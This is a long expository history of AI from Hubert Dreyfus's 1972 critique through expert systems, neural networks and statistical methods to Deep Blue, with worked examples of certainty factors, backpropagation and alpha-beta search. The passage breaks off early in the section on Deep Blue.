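# Progress in AI since Dreyfus's 1972 critique, and the milestones taken as signs that AGI is near

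## What did Hubert Dreyfus argue in 1972?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people. For most of its history the field has produced narrow AI, systems that each do one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human intelligence, though people who use the term disagree about how broad that is. In the 1950s and 1960s most researchers hoped to achieve that breadth through symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, and the machine drew conclusions by manipulating them.

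In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI of his day could not lead to human-like intelligence, whatever it managed in logic or games, and he set out which activities he thought a computer could take over. Since then, AI systems have beaten the world's best players at chess and Go, won a television quiz, learned to converse on almost any subject and, in 2026, proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Critics had thought much of this beyond a computer. Each success has persuaded some people that AGI is close, but there is still no agreement that it is. People apparently disagree about what such successes are evidence of, a question Dreyfus took up early.

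### The forecasts he was answering

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said in a talk that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus (1965) quoted all four predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, two years before the deadline. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. Computer scientists at a meeting there the next year found it "sinister" and "hilariously funny".

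Later forecasts were no more modest. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Dreyfus reports that in a November 1970 *Life* magazine article on the robot Shakey, several computer scientists predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to fifteen years, and one at genius level a few months after that.

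Dreyfus compared the predictions with what had happened. One admirer had cited a computer's "new" proof that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles as a sign that the theorem prediction was coming true, but Pappus had given the same proof around AD 300. The chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and in 1972 Dreyfus still rated the computer a class C amateur at best. Government agencies had spent about 20 million dollars on machine translation by 1966, when a National Academy of Sciences report found that no useful machine translation existed and that there was no immediate prospect of any. In 1967 Newell gave up the General Problem Solver, which he and Simon had meant to solve many kinds of problems.

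Dreyfus saw the same pattern everywhere. Researchers quickly solved the simplest version of a problem, predicted that the rest would follow, and then stopped making progress. (Critics now call the inference behind such predictions the first-step fallacy.) But a late prediction may still come true, so Dreyfus needed a reason to think that more time would not help. He looked for it in what the researchers took for granted.

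### Four assumptions

Dreyfus found four assumptions underneath the optimism. Researchers treated each as an axiom, he thought, when it was at best a hypothesis.

The biological assumption is that the brain, at some level, works with on/off switches as a digital computer does. Neurons fire in all-or-nothing pulses, which resemble such switching, but Dreyfus read the neurophysiology of the 1960s as suggesting that the brain uses the rate of the pulses. Because a rate varies continuously, this would make the brain an analogue device. He added that even a digital brain might be a huge net of randomly connected neurons, which would not follow a program of the kind Simon wrote.

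According to the psychological assumption, which moves the claim from the brain to the mind, people think by applying rules to items of information, whether or not they notice. Depth perception is one example. The texture of a ploughed field looks finer with distance, and a psychologist would calculate the rate of change step by step, using differential calculus. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that the nervous system must also go through a sequence of elementary operations. Dreyfus replied that this does not follow, since an analogue mechanism could respond to the gradient directly.

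The epistemological assumption is weaker, and so harder to attack. It is only that rules could describe any orderly behaviour, and that a computer could use those rules to reproduce it, even if people follow no rules at all. Dreyfus's example is a man on a bicycle, who stays upright by winding along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. This rule describes what the rider achieves but not how he does it, and no rider consults it. He relies on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but cannot fully state.

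Dreyfus took a further difficulty from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Before anyone can apply a rule, they have to see that the case falls under it. If that takes another rule, the new rule raises the same problem, and so on without end. People escape this regress because at some point it is evident, given what they are doing, how to go on. A computer is not doing anything in that sense, so its programmer must stop the regress by supplying data that mean the same thing in every situation.

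This leads to the assumption Dreyfus thought the deepest of the four, the ontological assumption that everything relevant to intelligence comes in the form of separate, independent facts. Marvin Minsky, who directed the robot project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million for a very great intelligence. He told anyone still unconvinced to multiply by ten. Dreyfus doubted that adding more facts would help.

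### Relevant facts and the body

Dreyfus's best illustration comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher. In it, a child has been looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Every reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need an encyclopedia's worth of facts and more, since the number of facts people know is in a certain sense infinite. Minsky proposed building some common-sense geometry into the program. But Dreyfus pointed out that the sizes of boxes and pens settle the meaning only in a normal setting. If someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be inside a fountain pen.

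So the program must first recognise the setting from its features, and to do that it must know which features matter. At a social gathering, what people are wearing usually matters and the number of insects in the room seldom does, but we know this only because we already know that it is a social gathering. Identifying each context therefore requires a wider context to determine which features are relevant.

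Dreyfus had made a similar point in 1965, using the example of betting on a horse race. A program could weigh the horse's age, its jockey and its past form, and might do better than the average tipster. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, and if it worked from a fixed list instead, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Dreyfus thought people keep this open-ended range of possibilities at the fringe of consciousness until something brings one to mind.

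Dreyfus argued in the book that people don't get stuck because they have bodies, and he took much of this argument from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A person enters a situation with needs and abilities, so some things in it already matter to them. Suppose you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither, and you may want to spit it out. Once you think of milk, you can make sense of the taste and tell whether the milk is fresh or sour. On this account, recognition starts from a vague expectation of the whole, which gives the parts their meaning. The same expectation can guide different organs, so you can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance.

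Dreyfus held that no digital program had anything like this, and that all intelligent behaviour depends on it. On this view, human-like intelligence requires embodiment, which means having a body that acts in the world and responds to it. That is a large conclusion to draw from a description of how people do things, and it is the step in the book's argument most open to criticism.

### Where chess and Go stand

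A theory of this kind ought to say which tasks a computer can do. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | What marks it | Some of his examples | Can a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and situation make no difference | Memory games; word-by-word translation | Yes |
| II. Simple formal | Exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Nim; tic-tac-toe; theorems with a mechanical proof procedure | Yes |
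| III. Complex formal | Exact rules, but too many possibilities to work through | Chess; Go; theorems with no mechanical proof procedure | In part |
| IV. Nonformal | Meaning depends on a situation that nobody has made explicit | Riddles; open-ended problems; translating natural language; recognising varied and distorted patterns | No |

Dreyfus placed chess and Go in the complex formal area, and he said that a machine could in principle reproduce everything in that area. In practice, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially, so a program must ignore most of them, and it needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which ones. Programmers took these from human players. But human players use them with a sense of the whole board, of where it is promising and where it is threatening, and that sense belongs to the nonformal area. Dreyfus therefore expected heuristic programs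 to run into trouble sooner or later, and he said that how far they would get first was an empirical question.

His critics and admirers can easily get this wrong, partly because he renumbered the areas. In the 1965 paper, Area IV is the complex formal area, which includes chess and Go, and Area II is the nonformal area. He also moved checkers from the simple formal area in the paper to the complex formal area in the book, where he cites Arthur Samuel's successful checkers program as a case of heuristics working "to some extent".

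A computer chess champion would not refute the classification in Dreyfus's table, but it would remove some of the evidence he based it on. He had cited the failure to produce a chess champion, or to prove any interesting theorem, as ample evidence that the trouble had already begun.

### What he ruled out and what he allowed

Dreyfus argued that a digital computer could not, even in principle, produce adult human intelligence by applying rules to separate, context-free facts. This claim is narrower than his title suggests. He also made a looser empirical judgment that further significant progress was "extremely unlikely" and that such machines were near the limit of what they could do. The two claims need different evidence, but he often didn't distinguish between them.

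Early in the book, Dreyfus grants that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent. He saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an embodied agent from suitable components. He also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics and chemistry of a brain, though he suspected that the calculation might be physically impossible. He insisted that solving equations about neurons was a different project from the one Simon and Minsky had undertaken. He welcomed partnerships in which a person picks out the promising line and a machine works through the possibilities. As an example, he cited SAM, a program that had solved an open problem in lattice theory with a mathematician guiding it.

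Dreyfus was less definite about learning. He thought a machine might escape the regress of contexts by starting with a few fixed responses, as a baby does, and learning its way to intelligence. He noted that almost nobody was trying this. He doubted that it would work, because a child seems to need the same grasp of the situation to learn as an adult needs to act. But he said that the psychology and computing of the time could not settle whether it could.

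"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus's 1965 paper, compared AI research unfavorably to alchemy, but his complaint was about the method, and he left open that another might succeed. Alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt went on for centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus remarked that people did eventually get gold from lead, once they had given up alchemy and worked at the level of the atomic nucleus.

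### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, second in command of MIT's robot project, answered the 1965 paper and the articles that followed it with a long and very angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He separated three claims: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs had already achieved. He observed that researchers learn nothing from the claim that a limit exists until someone says where it is. Papert wrote four years before Dreyfus's book appeared, so some of his criticisms address positions that Dreyfus later adjusted.

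The best-known episode is a chess game, though it settles very little. In 1965 Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested, correctly, that he had been describing the state of the art in 1965. He was also, by his own account, a rank amateur.

Papert's stronger objection was what he called the superhuman human fallacy. Any human bettor at the races will sometimes overlook the decisive fact, just as the program will. If intelligence means never missing what matters, people lack it too. The objection is sound, and it shows that the infinity of facts doesn't prove machines must fall short of people. It doesn't address the smaller problem that people usually find roughly the right facts without a search, and in 1968 nobody could say how to make a program do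 so outside a narrow subject.

Papert used the term "unthinkable fallacy" for taking one's own failure to imagine a procedure as proof that none exists. Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that each word gets its meaning from the context while the context gets its meaning from the words, so a computer would go round in a circle. Papert replied that by this reasoning nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since each unknown depends on the other. He is right that mutual dependence doesn't prevent calculation, but in his example somebody has already written the equations and decided that only x and y matter. Nobody has done this for Bar-Hillel's sentence. Papert himself called resolving ambiguity in speech, vision and text a serious problem.

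He was also right that Dreyfus neglected quantity. Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, and drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the field's first years. He never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. When he did mention a number, he got it wrong. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Even with only five legal moves in each position, fewer than checkers usually offers, that makes 5²⁰ sequences, or nearly a hundred trillion. At a microsecond each, a computer would need about three years to choose one move. So the contrast he had drawn in 1965 between calculable checkers and incalculable chess does not hold.

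Papert also objected, more generally, that how thinking feels does not tell us how a machine must work to get the same result. Checkers feels as intuitive as chess to the people who play it, yet Samuel's program played it well with a very simple procedure. This seems to me the strongest point in the memo. If Papert is right, Dreyfus's account of perception and the body may be entirely correct about people and still set no limit on machines that work in some other way.

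Dreyfus and Papert were more evenly matched on whether AI research had stagnated. Papert complained that Dreyfus took his examples from an anthology of early papers published in 1963, and that he mistook the field's turn to specialised technical problems for a halt. He compared this to judging an aerodynamicist by whether he could build and fly a whole aeroplane. The criticism of Dreyfus's sources was fair, but the evidence he added in 1972, including the end of the General Problem Solver, came from the researchers themselves. Papert attributed such failures to the tiny scale of the experiments. He argued that a truly intelligent system would have to be large, with far more knowledge, money and programmers than anyone had yet supplied. The evidence available in 1972 could not settle which of them was right.

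### What would count against Dreyfus

Paul Armer of RAND had asked for "milestones", clearly defined tasks that only people could do at the time but that machines might one day master. In a note to the book Dreyfus offered the activities of his nonformal area. Together with the rest of his argument, that gives a fairly definite set of tests:

- A digital computer that became champion at chess or Go would count against his judgment that the boundary was near. It would not touch his argument about nonformal activities.
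- A digital computer that understood ordinary language, and read Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly both in the nursery and in the spy film, would count against his central claim. If it managed this without a programmer's list of facts and rules, it would also bear out his suspicion that such lists were the wrong way to go about it.
- The same competence in a machine with no body would count against his view that intelligence needs one.
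- A machine that began with a few fixed responses and learned for itself what matters across the open-ended business of daily life would answer the question he left open, and answer it against his expectation.

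## How did AI change between 1972 and the mid-1990s?

In 1972 most AI researchers supplied a program's knowledge by hand, as facts and rules. By the mid-1990s many of those working on speech and translation let their programs learn from recorded examples instead, and other parts of the field were moving the same way. Dreyfus had argued that facts and rules would never be enough, but the researchers who made the change seldom mentioned him. They switched less because of his argument than because rules took a lot of work to write and computers and data had begun to make learning from examples possible.

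### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more requests to fund AI. It asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess the field, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) combines his survey with comments by four other scientists.

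Lighthill approved of research that automated particular jobs and research that used computers to model the brain. He doubted the work on robots, language and general problem solving that was supposed to connect the two. He thought it had achieved little, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. Even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn had proved very difficult to build. This was an early example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy are often the hardest to automate.

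He blamed much of the trouble on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Dreyfus had noted this in chess, and it also happens as a program's store of facts grows. Rules of thumb could reduce the number of possibilities, but only if programmers put in a great deal of what people already knew about the problem.

Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of a chemical from laboratory measurements. Nilsson (2010), a historian of the field who had also worked in it, describes its analysis of one compound with 14,715,813 possible structures. Data from a mass spectrometer reduced these to 1,284,792, and adding magnetic resonance data left one. Lighthill thought the program's dependence on human knowledge was a serious setback for anyone hoping to build a general intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's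 builders, concluded instead that if specialised knowledge gave a program its power, researchers should collect more of it.

Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes* that money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up after the Lighthill report. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh lost its robot project, and Michie was still calling this an outrage years later. But the report's verdict was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council steered Lighthill beforehand, and that throughout his career he believed the best research stayed close to practical problems. He was therefore unlikely to admire research whose whole appeal was its generality.

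American researchers had lost support for a different reason. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Defense Department to limit its basic research to projects with a direct military purpose. This affected Nilsson's group at the research institute SRI. In 1975 the group demonstrated a system that talked an apprentice through reassembling an air compressor, and proposed working on jeep engines next. An official at DARPA, the department's research agency, could not see how to defend this as a near-term application and ended the project later that year. People in the field call such a loss of funding and interest an AI winter.

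### Rules taken from experts

The pressure for applications suited Feigenbaum's approach. During the 1970s he and others developed expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules obtained from specialists. Many of them were modeled on MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues built at Stanford to advise physicians on bacterial infections. It started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978.

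One of these, Rule 36, is about a genus of bacteria called bacteroides. To find out whether bacteroides is causing a patient's infection, the program looks for rules with that conclusion. Rule 36 has three conditions: the organism is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen. For each condition, the program searches for another rule that could establish it. When it runs out of rules, it prompts the physician for the answer. If all three conditions hold, it concludes that the organism is bacteroides, with a certainty factor of 0.6.

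Now suppose that another rule, using different evidence, supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. The first rule left a doubt of 0.4, and the program removes half of it:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. If the program asked about the organism's shape, a physician could type a question asking why and learn that the program was checking whether the organism was bacteroides.

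The experts behind Rule 36 did not necessarily think there was a 0.4 chance of some other organism, even though certainty factors look like probabilities. The formula also goes wrong if two rules rest on the same fact, because it counts the fact twice. According to a standard textbook that Nilsson quotes, such interactions became more common as sets of rules grew, and adding a rule often meant adjusting the factors of many old ones.

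MYCIN did well within its subject. In one evaluation, a majority of the judges found 70% of its treatments acceptable. Victor Yu and colleagues published a stricter test in 1979, in which eight specialists rated treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing whether each came from MYCIN or a physician. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's treatments and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five Stanford faculty members. The sample was small, and a physician had already summarized each case as a list of findings. Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely.

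Expert systems made money elsewhere. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built its VAX computers to order from many parts, and orders could be incomplete. From 1980 it used XCON, a program that grew out of John McDermott's work at Carnegie Mellon University, to check each order and work out how the parts fitted together. By 1989 XCON and its related programs had about 17,500 rules, and DEC put the net return at more than $40 million a year. XCON almost never needed anything like a certainty factor, because DEC's engineers knew exactly which parts went together. At the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, human analysts agreed with an 800-rule program's decisions about 98.5% of the time.

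### The Dreyfus brothers on skill

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research at Berkeley, did not think a program of this kind could equal a real expert. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they divided learning a skill into five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor has named. An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to put into a rule, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal, decides what in the traffic matters to it, and feels responsible for the outcome. A proficient driver coming to a bend in the rain feels at once that the car is going too fast, then has to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert slows down by the right amount without deciding anything.

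The Dreyfus brothers argued that people begin with rules and later stop using them. Most expert-system builders assumed that experts still follow their rules but no longer notice them. If the brothers are right, a physician pressed to state her rules can only go back to the ones she learned as a beginner. A program that applies those rules would be fast and consistent, and might become competent, but it wouldn't reach her level of skill.

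To show that experts don't reason their way to each decision, the Dreyfus brothers had the international master Julio Kaplan play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that he wasn't consciously calculating, but it doesn't rule out that he was following rules he was unaware of, and it comes from only one player.

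Some results fitted the brothers' prediction. INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine, performed about as well as hospital clinicians on 19 published cases but worse than the specialists who discussed them, and its builders did not consider it reliable enough for clinical use. MYCIN fitted the prediction less well. Its rules came from interviews with specialists, and in the blinded test its drug choices were at least as acceptable as the faculty's. The brothers could answer that much of a physician's skill lies in seeing what is wrong with the patient, which MYCIN left to the physician. That seems fair, but they would then have to accept that rules can match experts once somebody has described the case. The question of intuition hardly arose for XCON, since DEC only needed its orders to be complete.

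### Common sense by hand

These programs failed outside their subjects, and so did the language programs of the time. LUNAR, which William Woods and colleagues built for NASA, answered 78% of geologists' questions about moon rocks at a conference in 1971. But when someone asked what a breccia (a type of rock) was, it replied with the catalogue number of a sample, S10018. When the person asked what S10018 was, it gave the same number again. Woods explained that the program had no model of why someone would ask a question.

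Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, carried out typed orders about coloured blocks on a simulated table and could usually work out what "it" or "one" referred to. Researchers hoped to make such microworlds more realistic and then join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that this could not work because, unlike a table of blocks, business and the theatre make sense only to someone who already knows a good deal about what people want and do. Minsky had tried to capture some of this knowledge in "frames", descriptions of stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party, with the usual details filled in by default. But a program still had to determine which frame applied, a difficulty Dreyfus had identified in 1972. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

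Douglas Lenat thought the solution was to write common sense down, however long it took. He began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium of American computer companies in Texas. He expected people to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1995 he reported that 100 person-years of work had gone into Cyc. It contained roughly 100,000 concepts and about a million handwritten statements relating them, as many as Minsky had once thought a very great intelligence would need. Cyc could draw many sensible conclusions from this knowledge, but it was still far from understanding ordinary life as a person does, and people were still entering its knowledge by hand.

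### The boom and the Fifth Generation

Commercial enthusiasm had peaked by then. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, one company claimed in its brochure, "We've built a better brain", and added that expert systems don't fall ill or resign. The association's membership grew from about 5,000 in its early years to 16,421 in 1987, and most of the new members came from industry and government.

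In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Machines of the early 1980s could perform about 100,000 logical inferences per second, and the project aimed for at least a thousand times as many by running many processors at once. It had ten years and a budget of ¥54.2 billion, or about $380 million.

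The project built parallel machines, the largest with 512 processing units, along with a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. Evan Tick, a computer scientist who had worked there, praised its contributions to logic programming. But the software had no notable applications, and ordinary commercial workstations soon outperformed the project's machines. The fear of Japanese competition arguably had more effect than the project itself. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, for which a government committee recommended £350 million over five years. The programme revived the AI research that had suffered after Lighthill's report.

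Cheap computers also undercut the American AI companies. Those that sold expensive machines designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, gradually lost their customers to makers of general workstations. Customers found that they could write their own expert systems on personal computers, so many of the firms selling these systems closed, sold out to larger companies or changed their business. By the end of the 1980s, people were talking about another AI winter. But companies still use the same kind of if-then rules, now called "business rules", to decide such things as when to reorder stock.

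### Neural networks and backpropagation

The alternative to writing knowledge down was to have a machine learn it, an idea as old as symbolic AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network. A neural network is made of connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and in the simplest case switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. The network learns by changing its weights.

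In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn certain simple tasks. Suppose a unit should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold can't be below zero, or the unit would switch on with no input. But the sum of the two weights then exceeds the threshold too, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. Adding a layer of "hidden" units between input and output solves this problem, but makes training harder because the training examples don't specify the correct outputs for the hidden units.

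Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that this book, together with a philosophical prejudice in favour of symbols, ended research on neural networks. Nilsson doubts this, pointing out that Rosenblatt had turned to other topics well before 1969, and that Nilsson himself and others had already left networks for symbolic methods in the mid-1960s because those methods were working.

Backpropagation solved the problem of training the hidden units. Several people had found versions of it earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. The method works backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts every weight to reduce that error.

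A chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output can show the arithmetic. The input is 2 and the first weight is 1, so the hidden unit has the value 2. The second weight is 0.25, so the output is 0.5. The correct output is 1, so the network falls short by 0.5. Each weight then changes by the shortfall multiplied by that weight's effect on the output and by a small step size, here 0.1.

- Raising the second weight by one would raise the output by 2, the hidden unit's value. The weight therefore goes up by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, to 0.35.
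- The first weight affects the output only through the second, so its effect is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. It goes up by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, to 1.025.

With the new weights, the output is 2 × 1.025 × 0.35, or about 0.72, so the shortfall drops from 0.5 to 0.28. Training repeats this adjustment over many examples. A real network also applies a curved (nonlinear) function to each unit's total, because without one, several layers could do no more than a single layer.

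Interest in neural networks returned quickly, and a two-volume work by Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues sold 6,000 copies on the day it appeared. Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the revival because a trained network needs no theory of its subject. Most of the hidden units in a network that Hinton trained on family relationships did not stand for anything a person could name.

But the brothers suspected that networks would struggle with common sense too. A network has to treat new cases like the old ones they resemble, and any two things resemble each other in some respect. People largely agree about which resemblances matter, perhaps because they have similar bodies and needs. A network's designer has to build in a preference for some resemblances over others, and a preference that suits one setting may not suit another. Symbolic researchers had a different complaint. Chauvet (2018),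 in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, recalls that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought networks could at most be the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs. They argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that nothing in the design of a network guarantees this.

### Counting words

Speech researchers switched to learning from data without settling any of this. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had warned that speech recognition would stay very limited unless the machine understood what it heard nearly as well as a native speaker. DARPA nevertheless spent about $3 million a year on speech recognition from 1971 to 1976. One resulting system, which relied on knowledge of grammar and its subject, responded correctly to 41% of its test sentences.

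James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon, instead treated speech recognition as a matter of probability. His program DRAGON looked for the words x that were most likely given the sound y. By Bayes's rule, these are the words for which p(y | x) × p(x) is largest, where p(y | x) is the probability of the sound if someone says those words and p(x) is the probability that someone would say them.

"Recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", for example, sound much alike. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better, with a probability of 0.05 against 0.04, but people say "recognize speech" twenty times as often, with a probability of 0.002 against 0.0001. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each phrase, which gives 0.00008 for "recognize speech" and 0.000005 for "wreck a nice beach". It chooses "recognize speech", by a factor of sixteen, without using the meaning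 of either phrase.

Baker kept the calculation manageable by assuming that each word depends only on the one before it. The assumption is false of English, but the method worked. In its first live test, which was small and limited to chess moves, DRAGON got every word right in nine spoken sentences. The method then spread through the field, and Baker and his wife Janet founded a company that sold dictation software based on it.

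From the late 1980s, a group at IBM applied the same formula to translation. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. A computer used well over a million pairs of sentences to estimate which English and French words tend to translate each other, without being given a grammar. In government tests in 1993, judges found the IBM system's English more fluent than that of Systran, a long-established rule-based system, but less faithful to the original.

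### Dreyfus's part in the change

Dreyfus had little direct influence on any of this. Lighthill did not include him among the fifty or so people he thanked for their help. Newell wrote in a history of the field that the replies to Dreyfus had "simply not engaged" his central objection, which AI researchers treated as a non-issue. Rosenblatt had argued for learning before Dreyfus published anything about AI, for the practical reason that it is easier to build a device that can acquire an ability than to specify the ability in advance. Winograd is the main exception. He lost faith in symbolic AI and began teaching computer science students at Stanford about Martin Heidegger, one of the philosophers Dreyfus relied on. But he then studied how people interact with computers and did not build learning machines.

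Cost and equipment explain most of the change. Rule-based systems needed specialists' time, which was expensive, and each new rule could interfere with the old ones. The price of computing kept falling, which helped methods that consisted mainly of arithmetic. Statistical methods also needed machine-readable recordings and text, which were scarce in 1972 and much less so by 1990.

Of these cases, Cyc's is the hardest to explain by cost. If the expense of writing down facts had been the only obstacle, a million statements should have given Cyc more common sense than they did. Dreyfus could say that he had predicted this, since facts are of little use to a machine that can't tell which ones matter. Papert could say that an intelligent system would have to be much larger than Cyc. Nothing Cyc had done by 1995 showed which of them was right.

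The statistical programs did not support Dreyfus's claim that intelligence requires a body. He had also held that translating natural language requires a grasp of the situation, but IBM's program had neither a body nor that grasp, and it translated tolerably well by counting. Given Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen," it could have chosen a meaning for "pen" only from the words that usually appear near it. How much further counting could go depended on data and computing power that nobody had in 1995. Neural networks needed even more of both, and they did not overtake older methods of image recognition until 2012.

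## How did Deep Blue and Watson win, and what did their wins show?

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2011 another IBM system, Watson, beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Neither win depended on neural networks. Chess programmers had kept using search, the method Dreyfus had watched fail in the 1960s. Watson's builders combined hand-built language analysis with statistical methods like those speech researchers had adopted.

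### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

Mac Hack, the program that beat Dreyfus at MIT in 1967, contained about fifty rules of thumb that Richard Greenblatt drew from his own knowledge of chess, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. Beating Dreyfus was not much of a test of the program. He described himself as a "rank amateur", and a chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) thought even that was too generous and called him a beginner.

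Dreyfus reported only that one program had lost to a ten-year-old, but *MacHack Attack*, an article on a chess website, repeats the claim that he said no program could beat a ten-year-old. In a note to his book, Dreyfus complained that Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* had turned his remark about the programs of 1965 into a prediction about all future computers.

Dreyfus was more interested in how Mac Hack played. In a difficult tournament position, it once calculated for fifteen minutes and considered 26,000 alternatives, while a human player considers 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus concluded that people must do something else before they calculate. One player, thinking aloud for a psychological study, first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculation "counting out",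 and thought a digital computer could only count out.

Dreyfus also predicted that programmers would try to make up for the missing sense of the board by adding more and more chess knowledge, and that the program would get bogged down in special cases. Mac Hack seemed to support his prediction, since by 1972 it had lost every tournament game it had played in two years.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

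The systematic form of counting out is minimax search. If you have three possible moves and your opponent has three replies to each, the program scores each of the nine resulting positions in pawns, with a positive score if you are ahead.

| Your move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +4 | +1 |
| B | −2, +9, +7 | −2 |
| C | +5, +2, +6 | +2 |

A good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for you, so each move is worth only the lowest score in its row. The program picks C, the move with the highest of these values. Move B could lead to the best position, at +9, but only if the opponent blundered. When the program looks further ahead, it repeats this at every level, taking the lowest value on the opponent's turns and the highest on yours.

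Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Examining A shows that you can get at least +1. The first reply to B scores −2, so B cannot be worth more than −2, and the program can skip the other two replies whatever their scores. It has to examine all three replies to C, because none of them falls below +1. In total, it scores seven positions instead of nine.

The number of positions the program must score depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it started with C, which is worth +2, it could give up on A at the second reply and on B at the first, and would score only six positions. The saving grows with depth. If the program always tries the best move first, it scores only roughly the square root of the full number of positions, so it can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

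Alpha-beta search drops a line only when it can prove arithmetically that the line won't affect the choice of move, whereas a human player ignores nearly everything on the board without such proof. No program can follow a chess game to its end from an ordinary position, so programs have to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. The formula for this estimate, called the evaluation function, contains most of a program's knowledge of chess.

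### Inside Deep Blue

Papert had complained that Dreyfus never asked what a much bigger machine might do. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that he set out to answer almost the same question by making a good chess machine about a thousand times faster. Hsu began at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s and moved to IBM with part of his team. In 1988, one of their early machines, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play.

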